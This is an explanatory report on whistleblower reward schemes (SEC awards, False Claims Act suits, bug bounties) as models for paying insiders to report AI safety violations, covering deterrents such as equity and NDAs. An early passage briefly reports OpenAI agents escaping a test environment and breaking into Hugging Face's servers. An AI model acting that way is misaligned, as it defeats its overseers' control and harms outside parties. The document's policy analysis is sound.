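# Whistleblower Rewards and Bug Bounties as Models for Paying People to Report AI Safety Violations

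## Why pay people to report, and what keeps AI insiders silent

A whistleblower reward is money paid for information about wrongdoing. US law offers such rewards to people who expose securities fraud or fraud against the government. Software companies run a related system, the bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a company's products under published rules. Both are possible models for a newer problem, which is how people outside an AI company can learn that it has done something unsafe.

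Safety violations can occur both at frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and at deployers, which use AI systems in their own products or operations. A frontier developer might skip a test that it promised in its safety framework, the published statement of the tests and safeguards it will apply to its models. A hospital, as a deployer, might keep using a diagnostic system after its own doctors have found that it misses tumours. In both cases, the proof is in internal logs, chat threads and test results that only a few employees, contractors or outside testers may have seen.

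Regulators are badly placed to find it on their own. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, point to the opacity of the models and to the shortage of qualified technical staff in government. Inspecting the finished product does not close the gap, because some dangers may arise while a company is still using a model only internally, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

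The Hugging Face incident shows how little of what insiders know may reach the public. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, which drew on The New York Times and is summarised in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier congressional inquiry. If the lawmakers are right, the two employees told only their employer about a problem that mattered to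 many people outside the company.

Taking such a warning further would have benefited mostly strangers, while the two employees would have borne the risk. A reward is meant to offset that risk by giving employees something to gain from reporting.

### Rewards, protections and where a report goes

Most whistleblower law protects people from retaliation rather than paying them to report. Wilson and colleagues describe this protection as a branch of employment law. If a worker reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the law or, in some states, endangering the public, the employer may not punish the worker for reporting it. If the employer does so anyway, the worker can seek reinstatement or compensation. These remedies aim to leave the worker roughly as well off as if they had stayed silent, and they can take a long time. Wilson and colleagues note that the aviation whistleblower John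 Barnett waited nearly four years for the government to finish investigating his retaliation complaint against Boeing, then about three more to give his deposition, and that he died by suicide while it was under way.

Unlike protection against retaliation, a reward pays for the information, whether or not the employer retaliates. An employee can collect one without losing her job, but she may get nothing, even if she does lose it, when the authorities never act on her tip. The law can offer both protection and rewards, as US securities law does, but neither replaces the other.

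The legal consequences of reporting also differ sharply depending on whether a worker goes to the employer, a government body or the public. Federal trade secrets law, for instance, protects a whistleblower who gives secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, or files them under seal in court, but not one who gives the same secrets to a newspaper. Reward schemes are narrower, since each pays for reports that reach a particular recipient.

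Much of what the press calls AI whistleblowing would therefore earn no reward. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 115 million views. But Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He was warning the public about where the industry is heading, which gave no agency grounds to fine anyone.

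Insiders, who work for the company as employees or contractors, can see internal evidence, while outsiders rely on the product, public records, or whatever access the company grants. Some people fall in between, such as the staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Insiders are more likely to know what managers were told and what they did about it, but they usually have more to lose than outsiders.

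Three existing systems pay people for reports. One is the agency award program run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The SEC investigates tips and pays tipsters from a fund of money collected from wrongdoers. A tipster must supply original information, meaning facts or analysis of their own that the authorities did not already have. The SEC pays only if the tip leads to a successful case and the wrongdoer pays a sanction, which here covers fines, damages and repayments.

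The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, lets a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf. The relator files this suit, known as a qui tam suit, under seal with a court and the Justice Department. If it leads to a settlement or a judgment against the defendant, the relator receives a share of the money recovered.

In a bug bounty, the company that makes the product receives the report and pays from its own budget once it has confirmed a flaw that its rules cover. The process requires neither a court nor any wrongdoing.

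### Equity and silence agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, is the best-known example of what an AI insider stands to lose. The company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back his vested equity, which he had already earned as pay, if he refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity's value at nearly $2 million, while the law student Ben Gantt puts it at about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and later dropped the non-disparagement terms that departing staff had felt pressured to accept.

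OpenAI could make the threat because equity is a large part of compensation at many leading AI developers, and much of it is in private companies whose shares have no open market. To turn their equity into cash, employees often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale of shares that the company arranges and controls. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this gives employers unusual leverage, and that a court might treat the value of private shares as too speculative to compensate. A worker could then win a retaliation case but not recover most of what the employer took.

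Coxon's timing also supports this. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and told Mills he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, however.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to address them. Some said they feared retaliation. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This is as awkward for rewards as for protections, because a scheme that pays out of a sanction needs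 a rule for somebody to have broken. (California has since protected some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, and Congress has broader bills before it.)

A month after the letter, OpenAI employees filed a complaint under the securities laws, alleging that the company's agreements made staff waive the compensation Congress had intended for whistleblowers and get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI maintained that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. The SEC treats agreements that impede reports to it as violations in their own right, so such a waiver would be unlikely to hold up. But Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not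 know that they are.

Some AI staff have given similar testimony directly. Wilson and colleagues quote one anonymous employee from a survey who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Another expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Wilson and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, selected these few answers and gave no counts. Ganz and Koch helped write both this study and the 2026 article on Congress. The answers show that the fear exists, but not how common it is.

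### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

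OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules. On 1 October a spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October the company called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

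Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his assignment. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the matter within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, says he removed sensitive details from whatever he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

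The public record does not show who is right. A company with valuable model designs has good reason to police how staff handle them, and none of the three claims to have reported a violation to a government agency. But the deterrent effect is the same either way. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone has to guess where the line is. Wang told those who remained that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

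The reported phone checks may matter as much to a reward scheme as the firings, because a tipster needs evidence, and gathering it can look exactly like mishandling sensitive information. Anonymity also protects an AI insider less than it would protect a trader at a bank with thousands of them. If only five people have seen a test result, a tip that describes it narrows the suspects to those five.

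### Careers, visas and access

Reporting can damage an insider's career even after they leave the company. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and people move among them and the small institutions that check their work. Korbak had been at Anthropic before OpenAI, Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research. Coxon had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI. In a field this small, a reputation as a leaker spreads quickly. It is hard to establish how often that reputation keeps someone from being hired, since employers seldom give the true reason for rejecting a candidate.

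Many AI researchers in the United States also depend on their employer for the right to live there. After losing a job, the holder of an H-1B, the main US visa for specialist workers, generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave, which is far less time than an investigation takes. Visa status was not the deciding issue in any of the cases above, so how much it deters reporting is an inference from the immigration rules.

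Outside testers have no equity or job at the company to lose, but they depend on access to its models. A developer can withdraw that access by suspending an account or invoking its terms of service, and losing access to one major model could end a project that took a year to build. Sayidali and colleagues add that independent researchers who probe a system uninvited risk a lawsuit.

### What money could offset

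Forfeited equity and lost salary are financial losses, so a reward can in principle cover them. But the reward must be much larger than the loss because it is uncertain. An employee who is sure to lose $2 million by reporting, and who sees a one in ten chance of an award, would need an award of $20 million to break even, and more to make up for legal fees, years of waiting and risk aversion. A scheme that made awards likelier or faster could offer smaller ones.

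Awards do less to overcome other deterrents. An award might replace the earnings of a ruined career, but it cannot extend a visa that expires in two months or help a worker who wrongly believes that a contract forbids reporting. Insiders may also lose something other than money. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been "much more than a job" to them and that its mission was central to their lives. People who feel that way may not want to be paid for reporting the company. Payment could also make their testimony less credible, since having nothing to gain was part of the case for believing someone like Coxon.

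Kokotajlo and Coxon both spoke out without the prospect of a reward, but their cases are weak evidence that other AI insiders don't need one. The two are known because the consequences of speaking out didn't stop them, while colleagues who weighed the same consequences kept quiet. Any reward scheme for AI safety is aimed at those colleagues, so its designers need to work out which of the consequences that deter them money can offset.

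## The SEC program: from tip to award

Congress created the SEC's award program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis of 2008. According to Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026), the Senate committee behind the program wrote that whistleblowers often risk "career suicide" and wanted awards large enough to make up for that. The SEC (2011) adopted seventeen rules on who can claim an award and how. By the autumn of 2024, the program had awarded more than $2.2 billion, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

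Suppose an engineer at a privately held AI developer has the job of testing whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Her managers skip the tests to meet a launch date. A month later, they tell investors in a funding round that the model passed. The engineer has the logs, which contain no test runs for that model, and she decides to report the company to the SEC.

### Filing the tip

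A whistleblower starts by filing Form TCR, short for "tip, complaint or referral". She can stay anonymous if a lawyer files the form for her, but the SEC must learn who she is before it pays her. She does not have to be an American or an employee of the company she reports.

Her tip must contain original information. Under the current rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, this can come from independent knowledge or independent analysis. What the engineer saw at work counts as knowledge. Analysis can start from public material if it reveals something the public does not generally know. An outside researcher could therefore also qualify by testing a released model and finding that the company had lied to its shareholders about it.

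The rules generally exclude some insiders from awards, including compliance and internal audit staff, executives who heard of the misconduct through the company's compliance process, and outside firms hired to investigate it. These people usually become eligible 120 days after they raise the matter with the company's senior legal or compliance officers, or sooner if they reasonably believe a report will prevent serious financial harm to investors. A developer could argue that an employee whose main job is to check its models against its safety framework does compliance work and has to wait. The engineer only runs tests, so she can probably file at once.

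The tip must also be voluntary, meaning that the whistleblower sends it before the SEC, Congress or certain other authorities ask her about the subject. *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rogers, 2026) describes a man who told journalists about misconduct at a large company. The SEC opened an investigation based on the news reports, and within days a congressional committee asked him for an interview. Doe cooperated, but he filed Form TCR more than eleven months after the SEC's staff first contacted him. The SEC accepted that his information had led to a successful case, but refused him an award because his tip was not voluntary.

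In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the SEC's definition of "voluntarily". Rogers explained that speaking to the press does not itself disqualify whistleblowers, as long as they also give the information to the SEC or another listed authority before officials ask for it. The court told the SEC to reconsider whether Doe deserved an exemption, because the agency had done little more than restate the law's goals when it answered his request. The ruling matters for AI insiders because several have first raised their concerns in an open letter or a newspaper. They can lose a claim to an award they didn't know they had if a congressional committee investigating the company writes to them before they report to the SEC or another listed authority.

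The engineer may prefer to tell her own company first. If she sends the SEC the same information within 120 days, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) treats her as having come forward on the day of her internal report, so a colleague who files in the meantime does not count as having reported first. If the company investigates and reports itself to the SEC, she also gets credit for the information it hands over.

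An employee who reports only inside the company gets no award. In *Jane Doe v. SEC*, a woman complained internally, and her company passed her allegations to the government. The SEC investigated and collected a penalty. She wrote to the SEC herself only after that, and it denied her claim. The D.C. Circuit upheld the denial in May 2026. It declined to consider her argument that she had not known she needed to contact the SEC directly, because she had not raised it with the agency. Likewise, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring would not have earned an award for that warning alone, even if it had exposed a securities violation.

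### From triage to payment

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to 30 September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of them. Staff have to sort the tips and send investigators those that look specific and credible. The agency brought only 348 enforcement actions the following year, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), so most tips cannot have led to a case.

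If investigators take up the engineer's tip, they may ask her to explain the logs or name other witnesses. She can earn an award only if her information led to the success of the case, either by causing the SEC to open an investigation or by contributing significantly to an existing one. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded about $2 million to someone whose tip had prompted it to investigate an ongoing investment fraud. Another whistleblower explained complicated transactions to staff who were already investigating, and helped them prepare subpoenas. That person won an award but received no payment, because the SEC had collected nothing from the wrongdoer by the time of the final order.

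The case must also produce sanctions of more than $1 million. When it does, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and whistleblowers have 90 calendar days to apply for an award, according to the SEC's instructions. Staff review the application and issue a preliminary determination recommending an award or a denial. The claimant can contest the determination before the SEC makes its final decision, and can appeal a denial in federal court.

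The engineer will wait years for her award, because the SEC can't pay her until the investigation and any litigation are over and the money has been collected. An appeal adds more time. The SEC turned John Doe down in March 2023, and the court ruled three years later. In fiscal 2025, staff recommended 82 awards in preliminary determinations but only 48 people received final awards, so some claimants probably ended the year with a favourable recommendation and no money.

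The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which is financed entirely by sanctions collected from violators. It therefore does not need a yearly appropriation to pay whistleblowers, and it does not take their awards out of the compensation due to defrauded investors. The fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. It paid out $170 million that year, much more than the $60 million in new awards, because it was still paying awards from earlier years.

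### How the SEC sets the award share

The whistleblowers in a case together receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC presumes an award of 30 percent if it does not expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million, which means sanctions of up to about $16.7 million. A claimant can lose that presumption by, for example, taking part in the misconduct or giving only limited help.

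In larger cases, the SEC pays a higher percentage for important information and for sustained help to investigators. It may also pay more if the violation was still harming investors, if it took place partly abroad, where staff would have struggled to find evidence, or if the whistleblower used the company's internal reporting system. It cannot lower the percentage merely because the award would be large.

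The SEC most often reduces awards because the whistleblower delayed unreasonably. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It reduced none for interference with a company's internal reporting system. The delay rule puts pressure on AI employees, whose equity may depend on staying on good terms with the company until the next share sale. If an engineer waits a year to sell her shares before reporting a false statement to investors, the SEC may reduce her award. If she also helped write the statement, it may reduce the award further.

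### Smaller awards and more denials

Awards fell by about 90 percent in two years and then partly recovered. The 2023 figures come from Wang, the 2024 and 2025 figures from the SEC, and the 2026 figures from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The averages are calculated from these figures.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
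| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The number of recipients hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the total fell because the awards were smaller. A few very large awards had raised the earlier totals. One award of $279 million, the largest the SEC lists, made up nearly half of the 2023 total, and two people shared about $98 million in 2024. When no case of that size is ready for payment, the yearly total drops even if the SEC treats claimants the same way as before.

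But the SEC also became stricter. Denials rose from 58 percent of its final orders in 2022 to 67 percent in 2024 and 83 percent in the first eight months of 2025, according to Law360's *Evaluating the SEC's Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025). In May 2025 the agency refused an award to people who had gone to the press before filing with it. It had previously waived filing requirements in some such cases, but it now disavowed an earlier approach of giving more weight to the information than to how it was submitted.

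The denial rate overstates the risk for someone with a good tip. Anyone can apply once the SEC posts a notice, including people whose tips never reached the investigators, and the SEC barred five claimants in fiscal 2025 for filing frivolous claims. The rate counts these applications along with those of useful informants who missed a deadline. But an insider deciding whether to report can't easily tell which group she would end up in.

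The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By early August it had awarded about $88 million, nearly 90 percent of it to three people. It awarded roughly $70 million more in the last weeks of the fiscal year.

Wang compared the median award in 2026 with earlier years' means when she described the average as a historic low. Her figures imply a mean of more than $3 million at that point, above the 2025 level. She was right that most recipients got modest sums, since more than half received less than $500,000. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center and argued John Doe's case, told her that small awards and technical denials were "self-defeating". Smoak calls the SEC "stingy" but also sees continuing support for the program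 inside the agency. Both Kohn and the law firm that published Smoak's article represent whistleblowers for a living.

Later awards may be smaller still, because the SEC is collecting less. WilmerHale puts the monetary relief from the agency's fiscal 2026 cases at about $1.1 billion. Even if the SEC collected all of it and every case came from a whistleblower's tip, awards of 30 percent would total $330 million. Outten & Golden, another firm that represents whistleblowers, points to a lean enforcement staff and the closure of some specialist units. Those limits matter for AI reports because staff need time to understand a tip about AI testing.

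### Agreements that impede reporting

Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anybody. It has punished companies for wording that could have discouraged employees from reporting, even where no one had tried to.

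The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. The agreements still allowed employees to talk to the SEC, but the agency reasoned that barring awards impedes reporting by removing the incentive Congress created.

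OpenAI employees made a similar allegation about waived awards in their July 2024 complaint to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair. They also objected to non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the agency to make OpenAI produce every agreement containing a non-disclosure clause and tell current and former staff that they were free to report, and to fine the company for each improper agreement.

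Monolith's fine was far below the $1 million threshold for an award. A tip about an AI company's contracts could also lead to a fine too small for an award, although the amounts vary widely. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the SEC.

The rule mainly helps an AI insider by letting her report to the SEC whatever she has signed. It is less clear how much companies fear it. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to employers, says the SEC has since played down cases of this kind. Debevoise still tells companies to check all their confidentiality agreements, partly because the time limit for securities fraud cases runs beyond the current administration. The rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. An engineer who wants to report a dangerous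 model to some other body has to rely on other laws.

### What securities law reaches at AI companies

The SEC can punish a company for deceiving people who buy or sell its securities, and some of what AI companies tell investors concerns safety. It has no power to decide how safe an AI model must be. To bring a fraud case, the SEC generally has to show that a statement was false or misleading, that it was connected with the sale of securities, and that it was material, so a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Some provisions also require the agency to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, while others require only that it was careless.

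These rules apply even to shares that have never traded on an exchange. In April 2025 the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a private shopping start-up called Nate, with fraudulently raising more than $42 million. The agency alleged that he told investors the company's app used AI to complete purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand. A private AI developer runs the same risk if it misleads investors in its funding presentations, or misleads employees when it arranges for them to sell their shares, because they are trading securities too.

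Once a developer lists on a US exchange, the SEC can hold it to many more public disclosures. The developer must publish a registration statement before it sells shares to the public, then annual and quarterly reports that describe its main risks. It must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of concluding that the incident is material. An employee can compare each dated filing with internal records. If a developer warned that its agents "could" escape a test environment when it knew that they already had, the warning might be misleading.

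So far the SEC has brought few cases about AI. In February 2025 it set up a unit for fraud involving emerging technologies, and it has told its examiners to check what regulated firms claim about their use of AI. Yet by March 2026 Debevoise had counted only one AI-related fraud case under the agency's current chair, Paul Atkins. Cases like Nate concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. To bring a case over skipped safety tests, the SEC would have to go further and persuade a court that investors cared about the tests.

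### The same skipped tests, with and without a misled investor

The engineer's case is fairly strong. Her managers said the model had passed specific tests, and her logs show that nobody ran them. The company would probably reply that investors cared about its growth and would have paid the same price anyway. She could answer that a model able to help build a weapon exposes its maker to lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of large customers. Emails from investors asking about the tests would help her. A vaguer statement, such as a promise to take safety seriously, would be much harder to prove false, and courts often treat such language as too general for an investor to rely on.

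Suppose the SEC wins and collects $40 million, and she is the only whistleblower in the case. Her award would be between $4 million and $12 million. If reporting is certain to cost her $2 million in equity, she needs at least a one in six chance of a $12 million award to break even, or a one in two chance of a $4 million award. If her chance is only one in ten, she needs a $20 million award to break even, and the SEC would have to collect at least $67 million to pay her that much.

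The engineer would get no award if the managers skipped the same tests but told investors plainly, in writing, that the company sometimes releases models before testing is complete and that serious harm could follow. Her logs would be just as accurate and the model just as dangerous, but no investor would have been misled, so the SEC would have no fraud to punish and no monetary sanction to share with her.

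The result may be the same if the company tells investors nothing about testing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence breaches the main rule against misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Listed companies have less room to stay silent than private ones because they have specific duties to disclose risks. A fine from another regulator alone would not earn the engineer an award, because the SEC pays a share of other agencies' sanctions only when it has won a qualifying case of its own.

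A developer can therefore reduce its exposure to this program by promising investors less about safety, without making its models any safer. Investors and customers can limit this by refusing to accept vaguer assurances.

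## False Claims Act suits: from sealed complaint to a share of the recovery

The SEC would not pay the engineer a reward if her company had misled no investors. She might still earn one if the company sold the untested model to a federal agency, because the False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly bills the government on false pretences. Congress passed the law during the Civil War to stop defence contractors from cheating the army, and strengthened it in 1986 by offering larger rewards to private people who sue.

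Unlike an SEC tipster, the relator who brings a False Claims Act suit can usually continue it even if the Justice Department declines to take it over.

### Filing under seal

The engineer's lawyer files the complaint under seal in federal court, so neither the company nor the public knows about it. Only the government gets a copy, with a written account of the important evidence she holds. The seal lasts 60 days, and the court can extend it for good cause, as Judge Willett (2026) explained in a November ruling for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans. While the case is sealed, the Justice Department investigates. It can demand documents, question witnesses and ask the agency that paid the bills what it thought it was buying.

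The review can run well past 60 days. In May 2026 the Justice Department promised to finish its initial review within 60 to 120 days, but only for suits about federally funded benefits programs run by the states, according to its *Civil Division Moves to Fast-Track Benefits Fraud Enforcement*. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) questions whether the department can keep that promise and warns that other investigations may slow down as a result. That slowdown could affect suits about AI contracts, which the promise doesn't cover.

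The seal hides the relator's identity at first, but once the Justice Department decides whether to join the suit, the court normally unseals the complaint, which names her. A person who sends the SEC an anonymous tip through a lawyer has a much better chance of keeping her name from her employer.

### Joining, declining and dismissing

If the department joins the suit, it takes primary responsibility for it and the relator has a secondary role. If it declines, she has the right to conduct the case on the government's behalf. This right is the main difference from an agency program such as the SEC's, where an engineer whose tip the staff set aside cannot sue the company for the penalty the SEC might have collected.

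A relator can litigate a suit himself, as Brian Markus did against his former employer, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne. He accused the company of misrepresenting its cybersecurity to the agencies that bought from it, and Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, HSToday reported.

But even after the government declines to join a suit, it can join later if it shows good cause, and then ask the court to dismiss the suit over the relator's objection. The court must give the relator a chance to be heard, but the Supreme Court made clear in *Polansky* (2023) that the government has wide discretion.

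Brook Jackson's case is an example of a suit by someone who reported bad testing. In September 2020 a contractor called Ventavia hired her to help run three sites in the trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Over about two weeks she repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, and recommended that they pause enrolment until the problems were fixed. Ventavia fired her on the day she took her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration. She sued under seal in January 2021. In a later version of her complaint, she alleged that Pfizer had won authorisation with fabricated or manipulated data, and that the government had bought the vaccine as a result.

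The department first declined to join the suit, then intervened to have it dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden the agencies with demands for evidence. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal and rejected her retaliation claim on 13 November 2026. No jury heard her allegations. An AI insider could meet the same response if she challenged the testing of a model that the government relied on and wanted to keep.

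Such dismissals are rare but increasing. Senator Charles Grassley, who wrote the 1986 amendments, counted about 25 in 2025, up from an average of about six a year under the previous administration, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (2026). By comparison, relators filed 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025. In September 2026, the department told its lawyers to consider dismissal whenever they decline a case, and to keep considering it as the case goes on. Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the change before leaving for a law firm that defends companies, expects the department to use the power "more aggressively". He told Bloomberg that it would consider whether the allegations have merit, among other factors, and that defendants could now petition for dismissal (Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026)).

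### Triple damages, penalties and the relator's share

A defendant who loses owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for every false claim. The U.S. Code's *False Claims Act* (2020) sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation. After the 2025 adjustment, the range is $14,308 to $28,619, according to PolicyRisk. Each invoice can count as a separate claim, so a company that sends thousands of small bills can owe far more in penalties than in damages. A court may reduce triple damages to double if the company gives the government everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation and then cooperates fully.

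The relator usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the department joins the suit. If the department declines and she wins or settles alone, she receives 25 to 30 percent, according to *What is the False Claims Act?* by the law firm Phillips & Cohen. The higher share compensates her for more risk and much more work. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud.

A relator can also make the defendant pay her legal fees, but only if she receives a share of the recovery. In a 2026 case against the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, the government settled for more than $13 million, but over claims different from the relator's. He received no share, and the Fifth Circuit held that he could not recover his legal fees either. Under this rule, an engineer who correctly suspects her company of cheating an agency but describes the wrong fraud in her complaint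 could receive no share and have to pay her own legal fees.

She should also expect to wait. One suit against the contractor Fluor, filed in 2013, reached a jury verdict in March 2026, and the court still had to calculate the tripled damages and the penalties.

### First-to-file and the bar on public information

Once one relator has sued, no other private person can bring a suit based on the same underlying facts. This first-to-file rule stops copycats from claiming a share, but it also excludes colleagues who hold other parts of the evidence. If five engineers know that the company skipped a test, only the first to file can be the relator, and because the complaint is under seal, the second may not find out for years that she was late. The SEC lets people who report internally keep their place in line if they come to it within 120 days. The False Claims Act has no grace period, so an engineer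 who first tries to fix the problem inside the company may lose her claim to someone who went straight to court.

A second rule generally requires a court to dismiss a suit if a federal report, a federal hearing or the news media has already disclosed substantially the same allegations. The suit can still proceed if the government opposes dismissal or if the relator is an "original source", someone whose independent knowledge materially adds to the public account. An AI employee could therefore sue even after a newspaper reported that her company had skipped tests, if her internal logs added something important.

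Outsiders nonetheless file a large share of all suits. The department says that people who search public government data for signs of fraud have brought more than 45 percent of qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024. In April 2026 it invited these data miners to explain their methods. Gibson Dunn points out that they have a particular reason to get the department to join their suits, since the public-information rule may otherwise bar them. Their method works on billing records and loan applications, but it probably could not uncover a missing safety test, which leaves no trace in the price of a contract.

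### What the suits brought in

Settlements and judgments totaled more than $6.8 billion in the year to 30 September 2025, the most ever, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam cases accounted for about $5.3 billion of this. Relators filed a record 1,297 suits that year, up from 980 the year before, and more than 780 in the first half of fiscal 2026.

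Cases the department had declined contributed $2.29 billion, almost twice the previous record. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from a group that promotes these suits, notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark, which manages prescription benefits. Both were on appeal, so about 83 percent of the declined-case total had not yet been paid. The other declined cases account for roughly $400 million.

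Relators received about $330 million that year, or 6.2 percent of what qui tam cases recovered on paper. Without the two judgments, their share would still be under 10 percent, well below the usual minimum of 15 percent, so other relators were probably also waiting to be paid. The $330 million was still more than five times what the SEC awarded that year.

Little of this money came from cases about technology. Health care cases produced over $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion, mostly because the government buys so much health care. Qui tam suits over defence contracts produced $553 million.

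### Can a private person sue for the government?

The Janssen case may also determine whether relators can continue to sue. Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and three Supreme Court justices have questioned whether Congress can let a private person use part of that power. Clarence Thomas wrote in *Polansky* that there are "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits. Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the court should consider the question in a suitable case.

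In 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first judge in the recent run of challenges to accept the argument. In the case, *Zafirov*, a relator had sued in 2019, accusing her employer and related businesses of defrauding Medicare, the federal health program for older people. Mizelle relied on the Appointments Clause, which says how the government must appoint its officers. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, a person is an officer if she holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under it. Mizelle found that relators meet both conditions, and she dismissed the suit because this relator had not been appointed as the clause requires.

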